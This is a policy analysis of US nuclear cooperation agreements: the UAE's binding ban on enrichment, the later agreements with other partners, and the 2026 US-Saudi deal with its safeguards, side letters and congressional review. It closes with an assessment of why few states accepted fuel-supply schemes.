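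Some members of Congress had doubts about the UAE for other reasons. Companies there had helped Iran obtain sensitive goods, and in April 2009 an American television network broadcast a video of a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family torturing an Afghan merchant. The UAE's renunciation of enrichment gave the agreement's supporters a good answer to concerns about proliferation, but it did not address the torture. Congress let the agreement pass. Stein (2009) had thought Congress unlikely to reject it, because the administration and some leading members considered the UAE's promises strong enough.

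In return, the United States promised to "endeavor" to take the necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable fuel supply, which was less than a guarantee, and to consider what it could do to help with used fuel. The more practical benefit for the UAE was advance permission to send used fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing. The American officials who reviewed the agreement accepted that a country without a reprocessing plant has fewer ways to deal with its used fuel, and saw an advantage in moving the material out of the Middle East. The UAE cannot bring back any plutonium separated in France or Britain unless the United States agrees.

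### The attempt to repeat it

In his letter to Congress, Obama wrote that the agreement could serve as a model for other countries in the region. In testimony posted by the Acronym Institute, the administration presented the UAE as having concluded that it could get the full benefits of nuclear energy without its own fuel cycle. In August 2010 a State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard". The phrase has come to mean a 123 agreement in which the partner binds itself not to enrich or reprocess on its territory. Many members of Congress also use it to include the Additional Protocol.

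US policy was less firm than the phrase "gold standard" suggests. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* describes how the United States insisted for more than a decade that partners give up enrichment, with varied results. But in December 2013, after a review, the Obama administration announced that it would consider each country separately and would not make renunciation a precondition for all of them. The agreements since 2009 show that not every partner has had to accept the gold standard, contrary to some reports.

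| Partner | Signed | In force | Commitment on enrichment at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | May 2009 | December 2009 | Binding ban |
| Australia | May 2010 | December 2010 | No binding ban |
| Taiwan | December 2013 | June 2014 | Binding ban |
| Vietnam | May 2014 | October 2014 | Statement of intent in the preamble |
| South Korea | June 2015 | November 2015 | No ban, and a joint commission may approve enrichment below 20% |
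| Norway | June 2016 | January 2017 | No binding ban |
| Mexico | May 2018 | November 2022 | No binding ban |
| Philippines | November 2023 | July 2024 | No binding ban |
| Singapore | July 2024 | December 2024 | No binding ban |
| Thailand | January 2025 | July 2025 | No binding ban |
| Russia, China, Britain | 2008, 2015, 2018 | 2011, 2015, 2020 | No ban (all three have nuclear weapons and enrich uranium) |

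Taiwan's agreement with the United States also contains a ban like the UAE's, although Kerr and Nikitin still describe the UAE's as unique among US agreements. Taiwan's agreement has no expiry date, and unofficial offices signed it because the United States has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission says the new agreement was meant partly to strengthen non-proliferation commitments.

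Vietnam states in the preamble to its agreement that it intends to rely on the international market for fuel and not to acquire sensitive technology. This statement is a political commitment. Vietnam would need American approval to enrich uranium it received under the agreement, but could legally enrich other uranium.

Jordan, like Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, signed a non-binding memorandum on nuclear cooperation with the United States in 2008. Jordan has uranium deposits and refused to give up the right to enrich. In September 2026 it still had no 123 agreement.

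South Korea had the strongest case for different treatment. It already ran a large nuclear industry and exported reactors, and it wanted freedom to enrich uranium and reprocess its used fuel. Its 2015 agreement with the United States postponed the dispute by letting a high-level commission of the two governments approve enrichment below 20%. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States opposed any use of that option until Trump changed the policy in November 2025. By September 2026 the two governments were negotiating the scope of a South Korean enrichment programme that would not use American technology.

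Governments have accepted the inspection half of the gold standard much more widely. According to Kerr and Nikitin, an Additional Protocol is in force in every country in the table, and the IAEA applies equivalent measures in Taiwan. Many of these governments would have adopted the protocol anyway, so American agreements explain only part of this. The difference still suggests that governments find it easier to accept more inspection than to give up a technology.

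### One rule for everyone, or a bargain with each buyer

Supporters of a uniform standard argue that every exception makes the next refusal harder to defend. If South Korea may enrich, Washington has to tell the next country why it may not, and any answer implies that Washington trusts one government more than another. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that the concession to Saudi Arabia also casts doubt on how long other countries will keep their promises. A binding ban also gives the United States a clear legal reason to respond when a government breaks it, long before anyone can prove that the government wants a bomb. Without such a ban, an enrichment plant under safeguards breaks no rule by itself.

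The record since 2013 fits the argument about precedents. The United States accepted a non-binding statement from Vietnam, then left the question of enrichment open with South Korea, and later accepted a possible path to enrichment in Saudi Arabia. This does not prove that one exception caused the next. Saudi Arabia had insisted for years on better terms than the UAE, and South Korea's demands grew out of its own industry. Most of the partners without a binding ban have not tried to build an enrichment plant, so the missing clause has made no difference in those cases so far.

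Opponents reply that a buyer who dislikes American conditions can buy from Russia, China or France instead. The United States would then lose the sale, its consent rights and decades of contact with the partner's nuclear industry. Leber and Menton report that the Trump administration wants more 123 agreements to regain ground from Russia and China, which use nuclear exports to build influence.

Buyers' choices give this argument only limited support. Egypt and Turkey both chose Russia's Rosatom while they had 123 agreements with the United States. The UAE's agreement was the first to ban enrichment and theirs did not, so the gold standard cannot have driven them away. Vietnam chose Russia for its first nuclear plant in 2010, before it had an agreement with the United States, and shelved the project in 2016.

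Generous terms have not brought American companies many reactor orders either. The United States gave India an agreement in 2008 that allows it to reprocess American-supplied fuel in a new plant under safeguards, but the Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India a reactor since. The UAE, which accepted the strictest terms of all, bought its reactors from South Korea.

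Jordan comes closest to the case that opponents describe. It refused the American condition and chose Rosatom in 2013, but dropped its plan for large reactors in 2018. Saudi Arabia also resisted the condition. During more than a decade of talks with Washington, it sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies but ordered no reactors from them. The standard probably delayed an agreement with the United States in both cases, but no rival supplier built a plant as a result.

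The argument also depends on other suppliers being more convenient than they are. The National notes that China has exported reactors successfully only to Pakistan, and that recent French projects have run far over time and budget. A country that wants the Korean design still needs a 123 agreement because the design contains American technology. That leaves Russia as the main alternative. Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, so it has a commercial reason not to help its customers enrich uranium. A government that turned to Russia to avoid the gold standard would probably get a reactor and a fuel contract but no enrichment plant.

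The American nuclear industry has problems that softer conditions would not solve. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the two newest American reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, have reactor vessels and steam generators from South Korea and pressurisers from Italy. A buyer comparing offers is likely to care more about price, financing and who can finish on time than about having to renounce an enrichment or reprocessing plant it doesn't want.

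Opponents of making the agreement a standard are more convincing about countries that do want an enrichment plant. South Korea would have been unlikely to accept a permanent ban in 2015, and a breakdown in cooperation would have hurt both sides, because Korean reactors use American technology and American builders depend on Korean parts. The compromise gave Washington another ten years of veto power over enrichment of the material covered by the agreement. A rule with no exceptions might have produced no agreement, leaving Washington with less control over what South Korea did next.

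New reactor designs may add to the difficulty because some need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which makes enrichment rules more important to their buyers. The National Academies note that American conditions could complicate sales of these reactors and talks with the more than sixty countries that had not ratified the Additional Protocol as of 2022. They report suggestions that the United States should rely more on wider access for inspectors, and look more favourably on black box plants or on arrangements in which the supplier designs, builds and operates the reactor. Unlike the UAE's ban, these changes would not stop a partner from building its own enrichment plant.

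## The 2026 US–Saudi agreement

The nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 does not require Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol, the two parts of the gold standard. It sets out steps by which the two governments could agree to enrich uranium in the kingdom, possibly with American machines. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even as a black box whose workings the recipient cannot access.

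### How Washington dropped its conditions

American and Saudi officials had discussed an agreement since 2009. Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* lists three recurring obstacles: enrichment and reprocessing, the Additional Protocol, and the role of American industry. The American position on the first two had support from both Republicans and Democrats. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and adopt the Additional Protocol, but it did not pass. In 2026 Rubio, by then Secretary of State, co-wrote the memorandum that accompanied an agreement containing neither requirement.

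The change became visible in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said on television that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, though Arms Control Today reported that it was unclear whether he meant that week's joint declaration or the later agreement. Later that month the administration sent Congress the report that a 2020 law requires when a partner has no Additional Protocol. According to ThePrint, the report mentioned extra safeguards for the most sensitive areas of cooperation, including enrichment.

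Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it two days later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced it together with a separate safeguards agreement.

### What the text permits

The agreement, published as House Document 119-191, runs for 30 years. As soon as it takes effect, the two governments are to begin a two-year study of enrichment and conversion. According to the Arms Control Association, which has reviewed the text, the governments will look for suitable technology, including designs that still need development or demonstration in the United States. They will also consider proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could apply safeguards.

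After the study, the governments will discuss whether to transfer enrichment plants or technology, and what domestic approvals each would need. Uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing". The United States keeps the right to refuse, as American law requires. Unusually, the two governments have agreed in advance to study how Saudi Arabia might enrich uranium and whose machines it might use. Unlike the UAE's ban, the American veto would not stop Saudi Arabia from enriching its own uranium in a plant it had built alone or bought elsewhere.

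A Saudi plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, enough for most power reactors. The two governments could raise the limit to 20% after a second study of enrichment at that level. Reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium.

Even the lower limit would leave Saudi Arabia with a large latent capability. Its two planned 1,400-megawatt reactors would need about 350,000 SWU a year. An enrichment plant with that capacity could make roughly 65 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. If it started with its own stock of reactor fuel, it could make one about every two days. The 5% limit restricts what operators may do with the centrifuges, and inspectors would probably notice a violation, but perhaps too late to stop it.

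### Inspections at covered sites

Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. For years it applied only the reduced version meant for countries with almost no nuclear material. It agreed to full inspections in 2024, after repeated requests from the IAEA.

Under the new bilateral agreement, the IAEA would carry out additional inspections. Its extra powers would apply only at "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia works with the United States under the nuclear agreement. All enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and related research under the nuclear agreement must take place at these sites.

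Saudi Arabia would have 180 days to give the IAEA a list of the sites, a description of each building where joint work takes place, and a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It would also report imports from the United States and any manufacture of nuclear equipment connected with the agreement, and update all of this information every year.

| What inspectors might want to check | Bilateral agreement | Additional Protocol |
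|---|---|---|
| A fuel-cycle plant built with American help | Yes, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site | Yes, at short notice |
| Mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs alone | Apparently not | Yes |
| A centrifuge workshop with no American involvement | Apparently not | Yes |
| A suspected secret site | The governments consult the IAEA about what to do | Inspectors can ask for access |
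| Traces of enriched uranium in the environment | Samples from particular locations | Samples from particular locations and over wide areas |

These rules are fairly strong for a declared plant. It would be hard to make bomb material secretly in a centrifuge hall that Americans had built and inspectors could reach the next day. The official American assessment of the agreement similarly describes the purpose of the rules as added confidence that material will not be diverted.

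A secret second plant is the greater danger, and the bilateral agreement adds little protection against one. The Arms Control Association thinks the agreement would not oblige Saudi Arabia to open an undeclared site. Inspectors might also be unable to work out how much uranium ore the country has, because they may get no information about earlier mining and milling. If Saudi Arabia later built a plant with another supplier, the bilateral rules would presumably not apply there, though ordinary safeguards would.

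Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to AsiaOne's *US Senate turns away effort to reject Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). He also acknowledged that the Additional Protocol would give inspectors wider access. The IAEA's board still has to approve the bilateral agreement, which must be in place before any joint nuclear work begins.

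The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. The guidelines accept other "appropriate safeguards agreements" while a buyer has yet to bring the Protocol into force, and Washington could cite that clause. But Saudi Arabia has refused the Protocol, so the bilateral agreement is hard to describe as a stopgap. The guidelines also expect buyers to have effective export controls, and the American assessment says that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Saudi Arabia has at least two years to correct that before any transfer. The assessment does not discuss the conflict with the guidelines.

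### What the side letters reportedly contain

Two confidential letters on how to implement the agreement accompany the public text. The administration has shared them with Congress but has resisted calls to declassify them, according to *What happens next as Senate votes not to block US-Saudi nuclear deal?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article carried by Dominican Republic Post.

Press reports describe two enrichment terms that are not in the public text. If the joint study favours a plant, the United States would build it in Saudi Arabia as a black box. Otherwise, Saudi Arabia could develop enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Arms Control Association. The association suspects that both terms are in the letters. One letter reportedly also gives American companies some form of preference as suppliers.

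The ten-year term, which critics have treated as a concession, could equally be a restriction. Under the public text, Saudi Arabia could start work on its own centrifuges at any time, provided it used no American material or equipment. A binding promise to wait ten years would be stricter, though still much weaker than the UAE's ban, and it would give Saudi Arabia a date after which it could say that Washington had accepted its programme. Nobody outside the two governments and Congress can check whether the promise exists or how binding it is.

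The letters may not settle everything either. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman who had read the classified portion, said that it included a blank page labelled "to be filled in later" (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal Opening the Door*, 2026).

It is also unclear whose centrifuges a black box plant would use. Urenco has a plant in New Mexico, but the British, Dutch and German governments can each veto the export of its technology. The United States might therefore have to finish developing its own design. American enrichment capacity is already short, and a law will end imports of Russian fuel, so a project in Saudi Arabia would compete with domestic needs.

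Secrets could leak before anyone had installed a machine. The Arms Control Association points out that Saudi experts might learn about the technology during the joint study. Later, the Saudi nuclear regulator might need details of the plant to license it, and the government would have to describe the plant to the IAEA. These leaks would probably reveal much less than the documents Khan took from the Netherlands. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant, as the host of any black box plant could.

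### Why Saudi Arabia wants to enrich

On legal grounds, Saudi Arabia can ask why it should accept a ban on enrichment when the NPT does not impose one on Germany, Japan or Brazil. According to Sharp (2026), in *Key Questions to Prevent Enrichment and Verify Compliance*, the agreement contains no such ban because the Saudis insisted on leaving it out.

The economic part depends on the kingdom's uranium deposits. In 2019 Prince Abdulaziz said that the kingdom wanted "to go for the full cycle", from producing uranium to using it. In 2023 he said it would make fuel for its own reactors and for export. Chinese specialists have helped explore the deposits. But *Uranium 2022*, a joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, described some of the deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine and others as only inferred.

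The commercial argument for a Saudi enrichment plant is weak. Buying enrichment for the two planned reactors would cost about $70 million a year at the price Urenco reported for 2025, which Saudi Arabia could easily afford. The country has no working power reactor yet, so a plant would have no domestic customer for years. Saudi Arabia might still want one to gain industrial experience or to avoid depending on suppliers.

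Saudi leaders themselves have given another possible reason. In March 2018 the crown prince told CBS that the kingdom did not want a nuclear bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". He repeated the point in 2023, saying Saudi Arabia would need a weapon for security and to balance power in the region. Two Saudi foreign ministers have made similar remarks.

These statements are good evidence that Saudi Arabia may be hedging, because latent capability is useful to a government that plans to match a rival's bomb quickly. They are not evidence of a weapons programme. The Arms Control Association says that nothing shows Saudi Arabia has broken the NPT, and that the country cannot currently make fissile material. The American assessment nevertheless lists some unresolved issues. Saudi Arabia denied reports that it had worked with China on a plant to make yellowcake,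 and would not comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah.

### Approve, reject or add conditions

Part of the dispute in Washington is about what the agreement says on enrichment. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked for the gold standard in November 2025. In December 2026 he wrote that the deal "doesn't let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, period", and that Congress would have to approve any change, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* says the text confirms that the United States will support a Saudi decision to enrich.

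Both claims go too far. The agreement authorises no enrichment when it takes effect, but it sets out how the two governments could authorise some later and leaves the United States free to decline. Risch's promise of a vote is also doubtful. A transfer of enrichment technology might need an amendment submitted to Congress. Like this agreement, though, an amendment that met the usual legal conditions would presumably take effect unless Congress blocked it.

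Supporters and critics of the agreement largely agree on which sites the bilateral safeguards cover, but disagree about whether that is enough. Supporters point to Grossi's approval and the short-notice inspections. The Arms Control Association replies that Iraq hid its weapons work away from the sites inspectors visited, and that a country whose leaders talk openly about getting a bomb is a bad place to make an exception.

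The larger disagreement is about what Saudi Arabia would do if Washington refused. Risch predicts that it would make a deal with China. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations have defended the agreement. According to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published by AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, the agreement is likely to give the United States more influence over the kingdom's nuclear development.

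China has shown that it is willing to work with Saudi Arabia by helping it explore for uranium. But neither China nor Russia has sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, although both already had nuclear cooperation arrangements with it. Both also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and either might prefer to sell Saudi Arabia reactor fuel instead. Risch's prediction is therefore plausible for reactors but much less so for centrifuges. An agreement limited to reactors would have dealt with most of what he predicted, if Saudi Arabia had been willing to sign one.

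Commercial benefits are uncertain too. Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia will work with "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add companies from other countries to the list. If the kingdom makes its own fuel, American companies will lose fuel contracts that could be worth more over time than some of the equipment.

Critics worry most about how long the consequences could last. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, asked what would happen in 10 or 20 years if Saudi Arabia changed its leaders or its mind. Iran is the obvious precedent, since the Shah's government joined Eurodif and the revolutionary government inherited the shares and the dispute. A working plant would be far more dangerous for a new government to inherit than shares. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also worries about other countries' promises.

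Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* favours approving the agreement along with steps to reduce the danger. Congress can impose such steps through a resolution of approval that attaches conditions to exports, or through a separate law. It could, for example, require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol before receiving any American technology.

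This approach has considerable merit because the reactors and the enrichment plant can be handled separately, and the United States keeps its veto over the plant until the study ends, probably not before the end of 2028. The United States could demand the Protocol then, when Saudi Arabia would have most to gain by accepting. The approach would work less well if the secret letters already promise a plant, or if Saudi Arabia can wait ten years and turn to another supplier.

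### What other countries could ask for

The UAE has the strongest claim because its agreement contains an equal-terms clause. Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE could reasonably request the same joint study and the removal of its ban. It already applies the Additional Protocol and has four reactors to fuel, so it is a better candidate for enrichment than Saudi Arabia on both safety and commercial grounds.

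Washington could refuse, but future partners would notice that the most cooperative government in the region still faced the strictest rules. The UAE may not want a plant, in which case it could use the claim to obtain something else.

Egypt has a similar clause but no ban to remove, so it could ask only for comparable help. Turkey opposed letting suppliers refuse a buyer because of its region, and could now ask why Saudi Arabia's region was not an obstacle. According to Inquisitr, Markey said the UAE, Egypt, Turkey and Iran might demand similar terms.

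South Korea's complaint would be about technology. It has a large reactor industry and the Additional Protocol, but the enrichment programme it is negotiating with Washington would not include American enrichment machines. Saudi Arabia might receive them despite having neither. South Korea's engineers may be able to manage without the machines, but the comparison would help the country argue for fewer limits on its own programme.

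Iran has no agreement with the United States and no legal claim to equal treatment, but it could make a political argument that Washington wants it to give up enrichment while helping its rival Saudi Arabia to consider it. Saudi Arabia would also face lighter inspection than under the Additional Protocol, which Iran applied from the 2015 deal until 2021. American officials can answer that Iran, unlike Saudi Arabia, hid nuclear work and enriched uranium to 60%. That record is a fair reason for stricter inspections in Iran, but a less convincing one for a permanent ban if the objection to enrichment is that governments and intentions change.

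AsiaOne describes the agreement as a template for others, since a May 2025 US presidential order calls for at least 20 new civil nuclear agreements by January 2029.

### Congress and the starting date

Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, as Reuters' *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reported that week. AGSI gives the date as 24 July, which must be a mistake, because the letter to the Speaker of the House is dated 24 August. According to the Arms Control Association, the Congressional Record noted the documents' arrival on 27 August.

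Congress was then in recess, and the committees' time would start only when members returned (Parks, 2026, *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*). The 90-day review was therefore due to end in mid-December rather than November.

In the autumn, Markey and Merkley introduced a resolution to block the agreement. On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking it up. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* that three Republicans, Susan Collins, John Kennedy and Rand Paul, voted with the Democrats, and that one Democrat, Chris Murphy, was absent after a stroke. Murphy's vote would have produced a tie, which is not enough to pass a motion. The resolution would also have had to pass the House and then, almost certainly, win two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

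The agreement was due to take effect on 14 December 2026, when Congress's chance to block it under the review procedure ends. Cooperation might not start then, because the two governments must first exchange diplomatic notes confirming that they have met their legal requirements.

Trump may hold back the American note. The day after announcing the agreement, he wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, but an official repeated the demand to Al Jazeera on the day of the Senate vote. Saudi Arabia has long said it would recognise Israel only in return for a clear path to a Palestinian state, which Israeli leaders oppose.

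Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Merkley and Markey have promised to return to the matter. They could try to attach conditions to export licences, as Congress once did with China. Trump could veto such a law, but that might be harder if it were part of a larger bill the administration needed.

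## Why few states accepted, and what the schemes did to latent capability

Few countries have made a binding promise not to enrich uranium or bought shares in the Angarsk centre, and none is known to have drawn on a fuel reserve. The five common explanations for this lead to different expectations about how governments behave.

1. The market already supplied fuel. Governments would then ignore the guarantees without building plants of their own, and would become more interested when supplies tightened.
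2. Governments would not give up a right that others kept. They would refuse to renounce enrichment even if they had no plans for it, but might accept the same offer without that condition, or a rule that applied to everyone.
3. They distrusted the guarantor. They would prefer a promise from a neutral body to one from a supplier, and those on bad terms with the suppliers would be the most likely to build plants.
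4. They wanted to keep a weapons option. Cheap fuel would not be enough to change their minds, and they would not accept a plant abroad as a substitute for one at home.
5. They hoped to profit from enrichment. Refusals would come mainly from countries with uranium to sell or reactors to export, and a share in someone else's plant might satisfy them.

*Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2010), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds national prestige to the reasons few states accepted, though prestige is hard to separate from the argument about rights. Yudin doubted that newcomers to enrichment could make money, because their centrifuges would be decades behind the best and four companies already had about 97% of the world market. But fuel accounts for only a few per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a government worried about its fuel supply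 could afford to enrich uranium inefficiently. Cheap imports therefore explain low demand for enrichment plants only where governments also expect the imports to continue.

### What developing countries objected to

Developing countries objected mostly on grounds of fairness and trust. In September 2006 South Africa's energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned a meeting in Vienna against "another kind of cartel that would exclude full participation" by countries that kept their safeguards commitments. The year before, Argentina had complained that some proposals would reserve the commercial benefits of the technology for a few countries, regardless of other countries' records. It thought a ban on purely national plants could work only if it covered every country and every plant.

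Leslie Gumbi, South Africa's ambassador in Vienna, summarised the views of fuel-importing countries for a UN seminar in March 2009. They would not accept any condition that hinted at giving up enrichment, and they rejected the assumption that the technology was safe in some countries' hands but not in others'. Gumbi linked this to disarmament, remarking that "you cannot proliferate what you do not have", meaning that the nuclear-armed countries were asking others for restraint while keeping their own weapons.

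Three months later the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, gave the IAEA's board a long list of reasons to distrust the proposed fuel reserves. The group argued that a supplier that cut off a customer for political reasons could claim the problem was commercial, which would disqualify the customer from help. The supplier could also try to block the customer's request inside the agency. The group objected to excluding countries whose safeguards were under discussion by the board, because some of those discussions had started from mere allegations. It pointed out that the reserves did not cover fuel fabrication. They also offered nothing for the many reactors that run on natural uranium, which made the group suspect that the real aim was to discourage enrichment.

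Several of these criticisms were sound, but the group also wanted all the agency's member countries to approve any scheme by consensus, which would have given each one a veto. Some in the group probably wanted to stop the reserves altogether.

Public statements cannot show which motive was strongest, because a government that wanted a weapons option or an export business would also talk about its rights. Governments' later actions are better evidence. By May 2009, the proposal for the IAEA bank included a promise that customers would not have to give up enrichment, but the Group of 77 still opposed it. At the NPT review conference a year later, the Non-Aligned Movement thought it premature even to consider such schemes without long consultations. Members of the movement held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, according to Harvey, yet nobody voted against the bank when the board voted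 on it in December 2010.

Objections about rights and trust explain fairly well why the schemes took years to approve and lost most of their conditions, but much less well why nobody used the reserves afterwards. Gumbi called the existing fuel market "successful and problem free" and acknowledged that the high cost of enrichment and reprocessing would keep most importing countries from mastering them for a long time. Few of these governments expected to use the right they were defending soon.

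### Seven countries compared

| Country | What it did | What this supports | What this counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Accepted a binding ban | The market, since it can easily buy what its reactors need | Rights and distrust, since it gave up what others kept and relies on imports |
| Saudi Arabia | Refused a ban | A weapons option, rights and perhaps profit | The market, since it wants a plant although imports would be cheap |
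| Jordan | Refused a ban but built no plant | Rights, and perhaps profit from its uranium | A weapons option, of which there is no sign |
| South Korea | Signed an agreement without a ban and now wants to enrich | Profit from reactor exports, rights and perhaps a weapons option | The market, since it has long relied on imported fuel and still wants to enrich |
| Iran | Refused plants abroad and free fuel | A weapons option, distrust and rights | The market and profit, since it had Russian fuel and its plants were too small to compete |
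| Kazakhstan | Promised not to enrich at home, joined Angarsk and hosts the IAEA bank | Profit, since half of a Russian venture satisfied it for years | Rights, distrust and a weapons option |
| Ukraine | Joined Angarsk, then imposed sanctions on it | Distrust of Russia, and the market, since it could switch to Urenco | The idea that distrust leads a country to build its own plant |

No single explanation fits all seven countries. The UAE is the strongest case against the argument about rights, but it insisted on a clause about equal terms with its neighbours. It apparently cared about fair treatment, though not enough to refuse the agreement.

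The evidence of a weapons option in Iran includes statements by former Iranian officials. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, quotes one of them, Mousavian, as calling Iran's programme a "virtual deterrent" in 2012. Mousavian later co-wrote a plan for a regional enrichment consortium. The evidence for South Korea is less clear. Its politicians have talked openly about nuclear weapons, but Fuhrmann interprets such talk by American allies mainly as pressure on the United States to do more to defend them.

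The offers also help to test why states refused, because each removed a different reason for refusing. The IAEA bank requires no renunciation and no single supplier controls it, which should have dealt with the argument about rights and much of the distrust. It has still had no customers, most likely because the commercial fuel market works. The Angarsk centre offered dividends but attracted few members, which suggests that profit was a weak motive, although the shares were too small to test this well. Iran refused the American offer of free fuel, even though it would have removed the cost of imports.

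The existing fuel market therefore seems to explain most of the low take-up. Most countries that import reactor fuel are missing from the table because they neither built a plant nor had a dispute over one, as one would expect if they were content to buy fuel. The argument about rights best explains why governments resisted binding promises, and the desire for a weapons option best explains the behaviour of Iran and perhaps Saudi Arabia. Distrust of a supplier seems to lead a country to build its own plant only when it has no other supplier it trusts or has further reasons to want a plant.

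If this is right, demand for national enrichment plants should grow as fuel becomes harder to buy. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that some countries are considering their own enrichment as a hedge against supply shocks, because Russia has more than 40% of world capacity and the United States is cutting it off as a supplier. It is too early to know whether any of them will build a plant.

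### How many countries enrich uranium

Yudin listed twelve countries with civil or military enrichment in 2010: Brazil, Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. All except Iran had working plants in 2004. Iran had a pilot plant but agreed that November to suspend its enrichment work. Argentina had a small, idle plant.

In December 2026 the number is at least twelve, with the addition of North Korea, which showed American visitors a centrifuge plant in November 2010 and may have started enriching in secret earlier. Argentina and Iran are again hard to classify. The WISE Uranium Project lists Argentina's plant without marking it as closed and gives its capacity as 20,000 SWU a year, about a sixth of what one large reactor needs, but the listing does not prove that the plant is producing anything.

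Iran's nuclear programme grew far beyond its 2004 size before the American strikes of June 2025 stopped the expansion. Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. In March 2026 the agency's director general said he did not know the plant's status, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* argues that air strikes alone cannot eliminate a programme of that size.

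Eight of the twelve countries have nuclear weapons, so their enrichment plants do not give them latent capability as defined here. Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands were the only countries without weapons that had working plants in 2004, and the same is true now, leaving aside the two uncertain cases.

Enrichment capacity has grown much more than the number of countries with plants. Zhang (2026) reports that China's state nuclear company opened two large centrifuge plants in 2023 and began building two more in late 2024. Urenco's expansion is increasing the latent capability of Germany and the Netherlands without adding to the number of countries with plants.

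In 2008 ElBaradei announced that some fifty countries were interested in nuclear power, and many people feared that enrichment would spread with it. The number of countries with working enrichment or reprocessing plants has stayed steady, but the recent schemes cannot explain the pattern. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that the number had been roughly constant since the early 1970s, more than thirty years before the Kazakh bank and the UAE agreement. The NPT took effect in 1970 and exporters began to coordinate their controls a few years later, so those policies may be part of the explanation.

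Enrichment is also difficult. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of a 2024 book by Fuhrmann, 18 countries have tried to develop centrifuges and only seven have succeeded. Those seven took an average of ten years to build a first demonstration plant and fifteen to build a large one. These figures seem to conflict with Kemp's argument that nearly any state can make a basic centrifuge, though some of the other eleven may have stopped for political reasons.

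### Would they have enriched anyway?

Countries that agree not to enrich may be the ones that never intended to, and this selection problem makes it hard to judge whether the agreements work. The UAE had no fuel cycle when it accepted a ban, so the absence of an Emirati enrichment plant today is weak evidence that the ban worked.

Since 2009, Belarus has opened its first nuclear power station, and Turkey, Bangladesh and Egypt have started building theirs. Unlike the UAE, these four countries never gave the United States a binding promise not to enrich, but none of the five has built an enrichment plant. However, all four bought Russian reactors, and Russia prefers to sell fuel along with them, so they too had an assured supply of a kind. The comparison suggests that the legal ban made little difference to what newcomers did in the first years, but it cannot show what would happen if one of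 them came to fear a neighbour.

The ideal test would be to offer the same deal to a random half of a large group of similar countries and count the enrichment plants in both halves twenty years later, but governments will never do this. A more realistic study would match countries that received an offer with others that did not but had similar enemies, allies, reactors, uranium deposits and engineering skills beforehand, and compare how each group's fuel-cycle work changed after the offer. It would have to measure early steps, such as research budgets and purchases of centrifuge parts, because finished plants are rare.

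The absence of new enrichment plants is weak evidence that a scheme worked. Suppose thirty countries each have a 5% chance of building a plant within twenty years. The chance that none of them builds one is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If a scheme halved each country's risk, that chance would rise to 0.975³⁰, or about 47%. Seeing no new plants would therefore only about double the odds that the scheme had worked.

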